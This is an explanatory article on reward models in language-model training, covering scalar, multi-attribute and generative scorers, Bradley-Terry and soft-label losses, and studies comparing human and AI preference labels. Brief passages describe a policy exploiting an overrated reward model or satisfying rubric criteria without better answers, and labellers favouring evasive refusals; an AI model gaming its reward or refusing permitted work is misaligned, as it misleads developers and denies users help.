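# Reward Models in Synthetic Data Generation and Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback

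## What a reward model is and the three jobs it does

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The number is a prediction of how much people would like that response compared with other responses to the same prompt. Developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) use reward models because training requires far more judgements of responses than people can supply.

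Human judgements are expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the price of one at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a judgement from a leading language model costs under a cent. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the chip maker NVIDIA finished training its chat model Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct on 300,000 comparisons between responses. At $1 or more each, human labels for those comparisons would cost at least $300,000. A big company can pay that, but Lambert notes that groups working in the open generally cannot. Human judgements are also slow, which is a worse problem than price for some kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses at every step, and human labellers would delay each step because the next one can't start until those responses have been judged.

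A reward model gets around both problems by learning from a modest number of human judgements and then producing the rest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked responses to 33,000 prompts. It trained a reward model on those rankings, then used it to score responses to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

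The scores are still guesses, and not very accurate ones. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models of this kind on labellers whose rankings were left out of training, the models picked the response those labellers preferred 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models may have had little room to improve, since the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

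### The vocabulary

One example prompt in NVIDIA's report is "What is machine learning?" A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a developer who submits this prompt five times will probably get five different answers, called candidate responses. A person or another AI can then read two of them and record which is better. This record is called a preference label, and a reward model learns from thousands of them. The language model that the developer is trying to improve is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule that maps each situation to an action. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the response.

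In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the policy to imitate example responses. These examples, like any training data, are called synthetic data if a model wrote them rather than a person. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own responses, each one receives a score (the reward), and training makes the policy more likely to write responses like those that scored well. According to Lambert, SFT corrects the model one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, while reinforcement learning from preferences works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

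Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model trained on human preference labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI supplies either the preference labels or the reward itself. Using the same term for both cases has caused some confusion.

### One prompt, three jobs

Suppose a chat model writes four answers to "What is machine learning?" and a reward model scores them 3.6, 3.1, 2.2 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 4. What happens next depends on which job the reward model is doing.

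The simplest use of the scores is to discard weak answers. With a threshold of 3, the developer keeps two answers, deletes the other two, and then trains another model by SFT to imitate the ones it kept. NVIDIA did this with whole conversations. A chat model played both the user and the assistant for three turns, the reward model scored each conversation, and NVIDIA dropped those below a fixed threshold. The chat model was at first Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an openly available model from the French company Mistral AI, and later intermediate versions of NVIDIA's own model. The model being trained receives only the text that passed, not the scores, and ordinary SFT gives an answer that barely passed the same weight as the best one.

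Filtering like this was a large part of why NVIDIA needed so little human work. It used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples in all of its fine-tuning, half for SFT and half for training the reward model and for preference training. Its pipeline generated over 98% of the fine-tuning data.

A policy can also learn from bad answers, by seeing what not to write. For ranking, the developer uses the same four candidates to build a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, a chosen response (the one scored 3.6, say) and a rejected one (the 0.9, or the 3.1 for a harder pair). Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the policy directly on such pairs, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy need not have written either response. NVIDIA had several intermediate models answer each prompt so that the responses would vary, and it built harder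 pairs from repeated attempts by its best model alone. It used a more reliable check instead of the reward model where it had one, such as an answer key for a maths problem or a short program that tests whether a response obeyed a formatting instruction.

Ranking also offers a way to compare reward models. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) uses different reward models to label responses to the same 50,000 prompts, of which 40,000 are mathematical and the rest are general instructions. It then uses DPO to train a small language model, Llama-3-8B, separately on each reward model's labelled pairs. Because the prompts and starting model are the same, differences between the trained policies should come mostly from the labels.

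In the reinforcement learning job, the policy being trained writes the candidates itself. In Ouyang and colleagues' setup, the policy receives a prompt and writes one response, and the reward model returns one score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make responses like the one that scored 3.6 more likely and responses like the one that scored 0.9 less likely, and the adjusted policy goes on to the next prompts. The policy learns only from the scores, with no approved answers to copy.

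Reinforcement learning relies on the score much more than filtering and ranking do. In filtering and ranking, the reward model usually scores text that has already been generated, and a developer can read a sample of what it kept before training on it. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy, which may then write text quite unlike anything in the reward model's own training data. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy will tend to produce more of it, and past a certain point the score keeps rising while real quality falls (over-optimization). A developer can use a reward model without taking on this risk. NVIDIA's own chat model never went through a reinforcement learning loop of this kind. Its last rounds of training used stored preference pairs, first with DPO and then with a variant that also accounted for the gap between the two scores in each pair.

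### Where the idea came from

The modern method goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), which used Atari games and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning traditionally relies on the environment to supply a reward, such as the points in a game. Christiano and colleagues instead asked a person to compare short clips of the agent's behaviour, and trained a model to predict the person's choices. The review *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that this could take human feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, with 64,832 human comparisons. People preferred its smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model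 ten times the size that had learned by imitation alone. In 2022 InstructGPT extended the method to instructions of all kinds, and labellers preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. In April of that year *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described similar work at the AI company Anthropic, where the reward model was called a "preference model". Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, published that December, kept human labels for helpfulness but had an AI write the labels for harmlessness. Lambert credits it with introducing the term RLAIF. In June 2024 NVIDIA released its reward model together with its pipeline for generating synthetic data, so that other developers could filter and rank without training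 their own scorer. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes RLHF as a standard step in training, but credits large recent gains in reasoning to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that method an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer, can take the reward model's place.

### What "pretrained" and "AI feedback" mean

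The release of ready-made reward models broadened the meanings of two established terms. The model card (the documentation page released with a model) for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* uses both, describing the model as "a pretrained Reward Model" for generating synthetic data and for RLAIF.

"Pretrained" on the model card means that the preference training is already done, so a developer can download the model and start scoring. The word normally refers to the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of raw text. NVIDIA's base model went through 9 trillion tokens in that stage. A model fresh from it can continue text but has learned nothing about which of two answers people prefer. NVIDIA therefore replaced the part that outputs words with one that outputs scores, then trained the result on HelpSteer2,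 a set of ten thousand pairs of responses with human ratings. NVIDIA warns that the model will need further training for languages other than English, and lists sixteen H100 or A100 data-centre chips as the required hardware.

"AI feedback" is the more ambiguous of the two terms. In *Constitutional AI*, it means that the labels come from an AI instead of a person. A language model reads two responses along with a written principle and picks the better one, and a reward model then learns from those choices. NVIDIA's card offers Nemotron-4-340B-Reward for RLAIF even though, according to the company's technical report, its labels came from people. Here "AI feedback" means that a model does the scoring when a developer would otherwise have to ask a person.

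Taken strictly, the second sense covers nearly everything, even InstructGPT, the standard example of RLHF, because its reward model also scored responses that no person had labelled. The name of a method is therefore a poor guide to whose preferences the finished policy has learned. That depends on who wrote the labels used to train the reward model. Human annotators wrote them for NVIDIA's model, while another language model wrote them for the harmlessness half of *Constitutional AI*, using principles that people had written.

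## How a reward model computes its score

Developers use preference labels, whether from people or AI models, to build a reward model that can score unlabelled responses. In the oldest method, they train a language model to output a single score. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward outputs separate ratings for several qualities, which the developer then adds up. Many newer reward models write an assessment that ends with a score or a choice between responses.

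### One number from the last token

A language model splits its input into tokens and computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each one. The vector represents the token in the context of the tokens before it. When the model generates text, its output layer turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token using those probabilities.

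To build a scalar reward model, a developer replaces that output layer with a much smaller one. The new layer multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, NVIDIA's base model has vectors of 18,432 numbers and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Its normal output layer therefore needs about 4.7 billion weights, while a layer with a single output would need 18,432.

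The new layer usually uses only the final token's vector, which is often a special marker for the end of the response. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so only the last vector can reflect the whole response.

At first the new layer produces meaningless numbers, and the labels don't supply a target score because they record only which of two responses somebody preferred. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. As Lambert sets it out, each response has a positive strength $p$, and the probability that a judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A reward model's score $r$ can be negative, so the strength is defined as $p = e^r$, which gives:

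$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If two answers to the same prompt score 2.0 and 0.9, the difference is 1.1. The formula converts this difference into a predicted probability of about 0.75 that a labeller would pick the first answer.

Training compares this prediction with the label through a loss, a number that is larger when the prediction is worse:

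$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$$

If the labeller picked the first answer, the loss is 0.29. If the labeller picked the second, which the model gave a probability of only 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the outcome the labeller didn't choose. Here that is 0.25 when the label agrees with the model's prediction and 0.75 when it doesn't, so the gradient is three times as large when they disagree. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly with high confidence barely change the weights.

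Labellers sometimes rank more than two responses. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that these pairs overlap heavily, and that when OpenAI shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples too closely). OpenAI instead averaged the loss over all the pairs from each prompt. Most developers also train on the preference data only once to avoid overfitting.

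### Why a score of 4 can be worse than a score of 2

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 3 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that the added amount can also vary from prompt to prompt. If a scoring function $r$ fits the labels, then $r + f(x)$ fits them equally well for any function $f$ of the prompt $x$. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another.

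This is a serious problem for a fixed quality threshold. The two answers above score 2.0 and 0.9. If two answers to a second prompt score 5.0 and 3.9, the difference is the same, and so is the loss. A threshold of 3 would keep both answers to the second prompt and neither answer to the first, even though the labels contain no evidence that the second pair is better. The filter may select by prompt more than by answer quality.

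In practice the offsets probably aren't arbitrary, since one network scores every prompt, and a threshold may still catch some very bad text. But training doesn't correct the offsets, because both responses in a labelled pair answer the same prompt. It is safer to compare scores only within a prompt, either by keeping the best candidate or by subtracting the average score of that prompt's candidates. Neither method can detect when all of a prompt's candidates are bad.

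Simple preference labels also leave out how much better the chosen response was. Lambert describes Meta's correction for Llama 2, which subtracts a margin from the score difference inside the loss. If annotators gave the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin is 3, and the model must score the chosen response more than 3 points higher to get a lower loss on that pair than a coin flip would. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. A margin wouldn't fix the threshold problem, because the loss still only compares responses to the same prompt.

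### Rating five qualities at once

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward learned from ratings of individual responses instead of choices between responses. Its training data, HelpSteer2, contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. Most of the responses came from several generations of NVIDIA models, with smaller shares from Mixtral and human writers.

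Wang and colleagues worked hard to make the ratings consistent. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. The researchers and their contractor, Scale AI, threw out about half of all the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 in the first collection to 0.79 in the final data. Part of that rise comes from the filtering, since the last step removed responses on which raters still disagreed widely. Agreement rose from 0.17 for coherence and 0.29 for complexity to only about 0.43 for both, so the model's training labels for these two qualities were much noisier.

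The architecture is close to that of a scalar model, but the linear layer that takes the vector at the end of the response as input has five outputs instead of one. Training minimizes the squared error between each output and the corresponding human rating, a method called regression.

A developer who wants a single score then has to combine the five. NVIDIA publishes weights for this on the model card, and the table applies them to an invented answer.

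| Attribute | What it measures | Weight | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall helpfulness | 0.30 | 3.5 | 1.05 |
| Correctness | All the relevant facts, without errors | 0.74 | 3.6 | 2.66 |
| Coherence | Consistency and clarity | 0.46 | 3.8 | 1.75 |
| Complexity | Expertise needed to write the response | 0.47 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail relative to the request | −0.33 | 1.5 | −0.50 |
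| Total | | | | 5.67 |

If only verbosity rises, from 1.5 to 3.0, the total falls to 5.18. Correctness would have to rise by about 0.67 to offset this. Lengthening a real answer would probably change its scores on the other attributes too, so the model doesn't simply deduct points for length.

The model still rewards helpfulness despite its low weight, because the helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 are nearly the same measurement, with a correlation of 0.94, and their weights add up to 1.04. Developers can also choose different weights. For a smaller reward model trained on the same data, Wang and colleagues used 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, and left out the other two attributes. Under those weights, the extra verbosity would not have lowered the invented answer's score.

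NVIDIA prefers regression because, according to its technical report, it separates real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length better than pairwise ranking does, and it predicts finer differences between similar responses. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained only on choices between responses may learn that longer is better, because longer responses do tend to be more helpful, whereas a model with a separate output for verbosity can distinguish length from helpfulness. That is plausible, but their main experiment compares reward models trained on different datasets, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from regression rather than better data.

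Regression also makes a fixed threshold more defensible, since annotators used the same scale for every prompt, but the threshold will still favour easy prompts. When NVIDIA used the model to rate Mixtral's responses, responses to synthetic prompts scored higher for helpfulness on average than responses to real users' prompts because, according to the technical report, it is easier to be helpful on a simple prompt. The right threshold also depends on which score is being filtered. If every attribute stays between 0 and 4, the weighted total can run from −1.32 to 7.88, so a threshold of 3 on helpfulness is a very different filter from a threshold of 3 on the total. NVIDIA's example code rounds each rating to a whole number, so ratings of 3.6 and 3.8 both become 4. In the model card, NVIDIA recommends turning rounding off for filtering and ranking.

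### The model's limits and NVIDIA's later designs

The model is limited to English and to conversations of at most 4,096 tokens, including the response. Wang and colleagues removed prompts that contained code because the annotators weren't programmers, so the human ratings provide little information about code. The model needs sixteen H100 chips because of its size. At two bytes for each of its 340 billion parameters, the weights alone require 680 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. According to the technical report, the models in this family fit on a single eight-chip server in a one-byte format.

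NVIDIA's later reward models mostly moved away from this design. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a successor dataset with more tasks and languages, and uses it to train both conventional and generative reward models from a 49-billion-parameter model. In December 2025, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) described a generative reward model that NVIDIA built from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an openly available reasoning model from Alibaba. The training data combined HelpSteer3, human votes from a public chatbot-comparison site and synthetic safety examples. By March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) was using the same type of reward model. This type of model takes a conversation and two candidate responses, describes the strengths and weaknesses of each response, scores each for helpfulness, and then ranks them.

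*Nemotron 3 Nano* justifies the change by citing several studies in which generative reward models performed better on unfamiliar material than Bradley-Terry models. That would make generative models harder for a policy to exploit during reinforcement learning. Because the studies compare them with Bradley-Terry models, they don't directly show that writing an assessment works better than NVIDIA's earlier regression design.

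### Getting a score out of written text

A generative reward model keeps the language model's normal output layer and produces its judgement as text. In the simplest version, which requires no training, a developer gives a general language model (an LLM judge) the user's question, two responses and instructions for judging them. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that asks for a short explanation followed by "A", "B" or "C", where "C" means a tie. A program then reads the letter.

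DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, gives scores instead. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) prints the model's full prompt. The prompt lists four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, detail and relevance) and, for each one, describes what earns 9–10 points, 6–8 points and so on. The model must then write further weighted criteria that suit the particular request, an analysis of the responses, and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each response, inside a box that a program can find.

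One of the paper's examples shows that a model's score can be only loosely connected to its written analysis. A user wanted current prices for some cryptocurrencies. One response said it had no live data and explained how to research the coins, while the other listed prices. DeepSeek-GRM weighted accurate prices at 30%, guidance on analysis at 20%, an updated table at 15%, clarity at 15%, and risk warnings and recommended resources at 10% each. In its analysis, it credited the second response with the prices and the table, the first with the guidance and clarity, and both with the rest. A crude tally of those verdicts gives the first response 55 points and the second 65, but the model scored the first higher, 7 to 5.

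The benchmark's label favoured the second response, so this counted as an error, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model's inability to check live prices. The label is debatable if the prices in that response were made up. Either way, the final score didn't follow from the stated weights, because the model generated the score as text and no program calculated it from the weights.

Liu and colleagues train the model by reinforcement learning on examples with known answers. When there are several responses, the reward is +1 if the model scores the best one strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. This reward depends only on the order of the scores. The descriptions in the prompt give a 7 some fixed meaning, but nothing in this part of the training makes a 7 on one prompt equal to a 7 on another, so a fixed threshold needs checking here as well.

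A model that writes its judgement can also produce a different one each time. Liu and colleagues use this to get a finer score by sampling several assessments, with the responses in shuffled order, and adding up the results. For example, if three samples give two responses 7 and 5, 6 and 8, and 8 and 5, the totals are 21 and 18. Eight samples raised average accuracy across their benchmarks from 67.9% to 70.6%, and increasing the number to 32 added only another 0.4 points. An ordinary scalar model wouldn't benefit from repeated sampling because it returns the same number every time, but it can help screen the written assessments. When a scalar model selected the better half of the 32 samples, accuracy reached 72.8%.

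### Choices instead of scores

The reward model in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two responses and ends its output with only a choice, "A" or "B". The researchers instruct it to first decide whether the prompt calls for reasoning or is ordinary chat. For a reasoning task, such as a maths problem, it solves the problem itself and judges the responses against its solution. For chat, it writes a set of weighted criteria, explains why it chose them, and compares the responses on each.

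The model first learns to imitate about 8,700 written judgements from stronger models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it receives a reward of +1 for agreeing with the preference label and −1 for disagreeing. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone didn't bring out the model's full reasoning ability.

A choice is enough to build a preference pair, but other uses need a number. One option is to take the probability the model assigned to the word "A" when choosing. Another is to compare every candidate with every other and count the wins. A third is to ask the model for more than a choice. One version of *Think-RM* (2025) ends its reasoning with a nonzero whole number from −3 to 3, whose sign shows which response is preferred and whose size shows how strongly. *RewardAnything* (2025) takes a principle in plain language along with the responses, and returns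 its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. A developer can therefore change the criteria by rewriting the principle, whereas a scalar model would need new labels and more training.

### Rubrics

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 both write criteria, but the model still decides how the criteria add up. In stricter rubric scoring, the criteria and weights are fixed in advance, a judge checks each one separately, and a program calculates the score:

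$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for "What is machine learning?" might give 3 points for saying that the system learns from data, 2 for a correct example and 1 for avoiding unexplained jargon. An answer that meets the first two criteria but uses unexplained jargon scores 5/6, or 0.83. A developer can see which criterion the answer failed, and the total can't contradict the individual verdicts as it did in the cryptocurrency example. The verdicts can still be wrong, and a policy trained on the total may learn to satisfy the listed criteria without giving better answers.

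The quality of the criteria affects how accurately a model judges. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own criteria before judging a set of difficult chat comparisons, its accuracy was 75.9%, about the same as the 76.1% it reached without them. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when they kept only criteria that had led to correct judgements. This filtering relied on known answers, which a developer wouldn't have for new prompts, so the result is more a measure of how much good criteria help than a usable method.

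### What the writing costs

A scalar or regression model processes the prompt and response once. A generative model processes the same text, plus its instructions, and then writes an assessment one token at a time, so for a 300-token assessment the model must run about 300 more times in sequence. Sampling eight such assessments means writing 2,400 tokens to score one set of responses. Liu and colleagues note that the eight can run in parallel, so the wait hardly grows, but the amount of computation still increases. They say this inefficiency holds back the use of generative reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning.

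Judging responses in pairs can take many more model calls than scoring each response separately. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes reinforcement learning with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. A scalar model would need 2,048 passes to score these responses. Comparing every possible pair would take 120 written judgements per prompt, or 15,360 per step, so developers have a strong reason to compare only some of the pairs. DeepSeek-GRM can reduce the number of judgements by scoring a list of responses in one assessment. Liu and colleagues found that this changed its accuracy by no more than half a percentage point compared with judging pairs.

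The extra computation doesn't always make the score more accurate. Liu and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model and DeepSeek-GRM from the same 27-billion-parameter base, using the same data as far as the two designs allowed. With one assessment per example, the generative model was slightly more accurate overall (69.9% against 68.6%) but clearly worse on tasks with checkable answers (59.8% against 66.7%). Longer reasoning doesn't always help either. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, generated far more text than DeepSeek-GRM and did better on the reasoning questions but worse overall.

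Developers can also save money by generating less text. Liu and colleagues suggest generating the criteria for each prompt once and storing them for reuse. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) has the reward model write out its reasoning only when an internal measure indicates that it is uncertain, so easy comparisons use less compute. How well this works depends on the measure, because the model would not write out its reasoning when it is confident but wrong.

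## Labels from people and labels from another AI

A reward model's score reflects the judgement of whoever wrote its labels. Many developers now save money by having another language model do some or all of the labelling, and they need to know how much label quality they lose. The usual test is to count how often the AI picks the same response as a person, but that count means little unless they also know how often two people agree.

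### How often people agree

OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labellers for their ability to spot harmful responses and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. It also hired a second group without this screening and did not use their labels for training. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers in the second group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labellers.

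Judging summaries is a narrower task, but people don't agree on it any more often. Stiennon and colleagues found 72% agreement among the labellers who produced their training data and 73% among the researchers. Agreement depended more on the difficulty of the comparison than on expertise. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons, so much of the disagreement probably came from details somebody had missed or standards the group hadn't settled, although discussion also puts pressure on people to agree.

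These figures limit what a test against human labels can show. An AI labeller that always picked the response most people prefer would still lose a point whenever the person who labelled the pair was in the minority. If two people agree 72.6% of the time, this ideal labeller would match a single person's label between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper one if every pair divides them in the same proportion, about 84 to 16. An AI labeller that scores 78% could therefore be close to the best achievable score or several points below it.

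OpenAI's reward models were at or just below the bottom of this range. They agreed with the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and with labellers left out of training 69.6% of the time. Because the gap is small, most of what they learned was probably common to both groups.

Labels also depend on how labellers understand their task. OpenAI told its labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, which the company said it really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from judgements made under a different standard from the one OpenAI used to grade the finished policy. The labellers also hadn't written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted.

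### Labelling with a written principle

*Constitutional AI* replaced the human labels for harmlessness. Anthropic started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests. The researchers had it criticize and rewrite its own answers to provocative prompts, and fine-tuned another model on the rewrites. That second model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour. People had written 42,496 of the prompts and a language model the rest.

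A separate language model, the feedback model, then labelled each pair. Its input contained the conversation, one written principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B), and ended with the words "The answer is:". In one principle, the model is asked which response is less harmful and told to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The researchers took the probabilities the model gave to (A) and (B) as the next piece of text and rescaled them to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.24 and 0.06 would become 0.8 and 0.2.

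The result is called a soft label, and it needs a slightly different loss from the one used for simple choices:

$$L = -t\log P - (1-t)\log(1-P)$$

Here $t$ is the soft label for response A, and $P$ is the reward model's predicted probability that A is better. The loss is lowest when $P$ equals $t$, which for a soft label of 0.8 means that A scores 1.39 points more than B. A hard label sets $t$ to 1, so the loss keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's. Anthropic found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time.

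In a second version, the researchers had a helpful chat model reason step by step before it answered. The model usually named the better response in its reasoning, so the probabilities used as soft labels were almost always close to 0 or 1. Anthropic therefore clamped every probability to between 40% and 60%, which limits the target score difference to about 0.41. Without this limit, the trained policy gave more extreme responses. The limit also discards nearly all the information about how close each comparison was, so each label records little more than which response the model chose and has only a weak effect on the scores.

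The feedback model based each label on one of 16 principles, picked at random, and the researchers found that this made the reward model more robust than using a single principle throughout. They then trained one reward model on the AI labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. About 57% of the labels came from the AI and the other 43% from people. People also wrote the principles and the worked examples that the feedback model read before each comparison.

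Anthropic used 438 comparisons, written and ranked by its own researchers, to test whether language models could label well enough. The models had passed 90% accuracy on the older half of the set, so the researchers added 217 harder comparisons. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy on the full set. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would compete with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, though the models available at the time had not quite reached that level. The same research group wrote the answer key and the principles, so the test can't measure how often the AI would have agreed with the crowdworkers it replaced.

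Crowdworkers rated the finished policies as more harmless than policies trained on human harmlessness labels, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it told workers simply to pick the more harmless response, and they often picked an evasive refusal. For the new evaluation, it told workers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an evasive one. The policies trained on human labels were therefore judged by a different standard from the one they were trained on. This makes the experiment weak evidence that an AI judges harm better than people do, but it illustrates a practical advantage of written principles. When a developer's standard changes, a model can relabel the whole dataset under a new principle, whereas with human labels, people have to label it again.

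### Labelling with an off-the-shelf model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of label directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their AI labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google language model trained to follow instructions but not specifically to judge. They used its labels for summaries, helpful conversation and harmless conversation.

To label a pair, PaLM first read the text and the two candidate responses and wrote an explanation of which was better. The researchers then added this explanation to the original prompt and measured the probabilities that PaLM's next word would be "1" or "2". They rescaled these two probabilities to add up to 1 and used them as a soft label.

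The researchers ran every comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, because language models often favour a response for its position. They then averaged the two results, so a response that PaLM gave a probability of 0.7 when it came first and 0.5 when it came second was labelled 0.6. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest version, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always picking the second.

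With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues compare the 78.0% with the 73–77% agreement that Stiennon's team estimated for people on the same dataset, and conclude that the AI did well. The comparison favours the AI, because the 78.0% covers only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, and these are presumably easier than average.

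The size of the labeller mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Agreement on summaries fell to 73.8% with a smaller PaLM 2 model and to 62.7% with the smallest. The best prompts improved on a bare question by only 1.9 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness. Some of those gains could be chance, since each test used only 3,000 to 4,000 pairs and the researchers chose the best prompt using the same pairs. Asking for reasoning usually helped, but the best prompt for harmlessness used two worked examples and no reasoning. Worked examples made the labels for summaries worse, and eight of them lowered agreement to 69.8%.

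### Swapping the labels and training again

Developers want a better policy, and agreement with people measures that only indirectly. Lee and colleagues therefore took existing datasets of human comparisons and trained two reward models for each task, one on the original human labels and the other on PaLM's labels for the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a policy with reinforcement learning, starting both policies from the same SFT model, a version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Human raters compared the policies' responses, with three raters judging each of about 2,000 sets.

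The raters ranked responses in the summary and helpful conversation tasks. In the harmless conversation task, they marked each response as harmless or harmful, because many pairs were equally safe. The trained policies tended to produce longer responses, which raters often prefer, so the researchers estimated what the results would have been at equal length.

| Human raters' verdict | As rated | Adjusted for length |
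|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful conversation: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful conversation: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful conversation: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
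| Harmless responses: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpful conversation, raters had no clear preference between the RLHF and RLAIF policies. This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones with only a modest loss of quality, because the policies were meant to differ only in the source of their labels. It doesn't show that the two are equal, since a study of this size could miss a small difference. Based on the adjusted figures, over half of the apparent gain on summaries may also have come from length. The summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 161 after RLHF and 164 after RLAIF, so training with either kind of label made them longer.

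The AI labels did clearly better on harmlessness. One possible reason is that the human labels came from Anthropic's earlier dataset, so the RLHF policy learned one group's idea of harm and a different group graded it. PaLM's labels may have been closer to the second group's idea of harm. If so, the result is better evidence about the particular people involved than about human labels in general.

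The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, scoring 74.2% against 79.3% on summaries and 67.8% against 76.0% on helpful conversation. Their policies nevertheless satisfied the raters about as well. Part of the accuracy gap arises because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model that learned those labellers' habits would score better on the test, but its policy would not please a different set of people any more as a result.

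PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the policy, so the policy might have been learning from a better model's judgement. When Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a labeller the same size as the policy, raters still preferred the result to the SFT model 68% of the time, or 59% after adjusting for length, the same adjusted figure as with the large labeller. In a variant where a language model gave the reward directly, the scoring model for helpful conversation was identical to the starting policy, and raters preferred the trained policy 66% of the time.

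All of these experiments used small policies from one model family, and the pairs came from existing human preference datasets. A developer who generates new prompts and responses might get less useful pairs, whether people or an AI labels them. The researchers estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, so they would be attractive even if they were somewhat worse.

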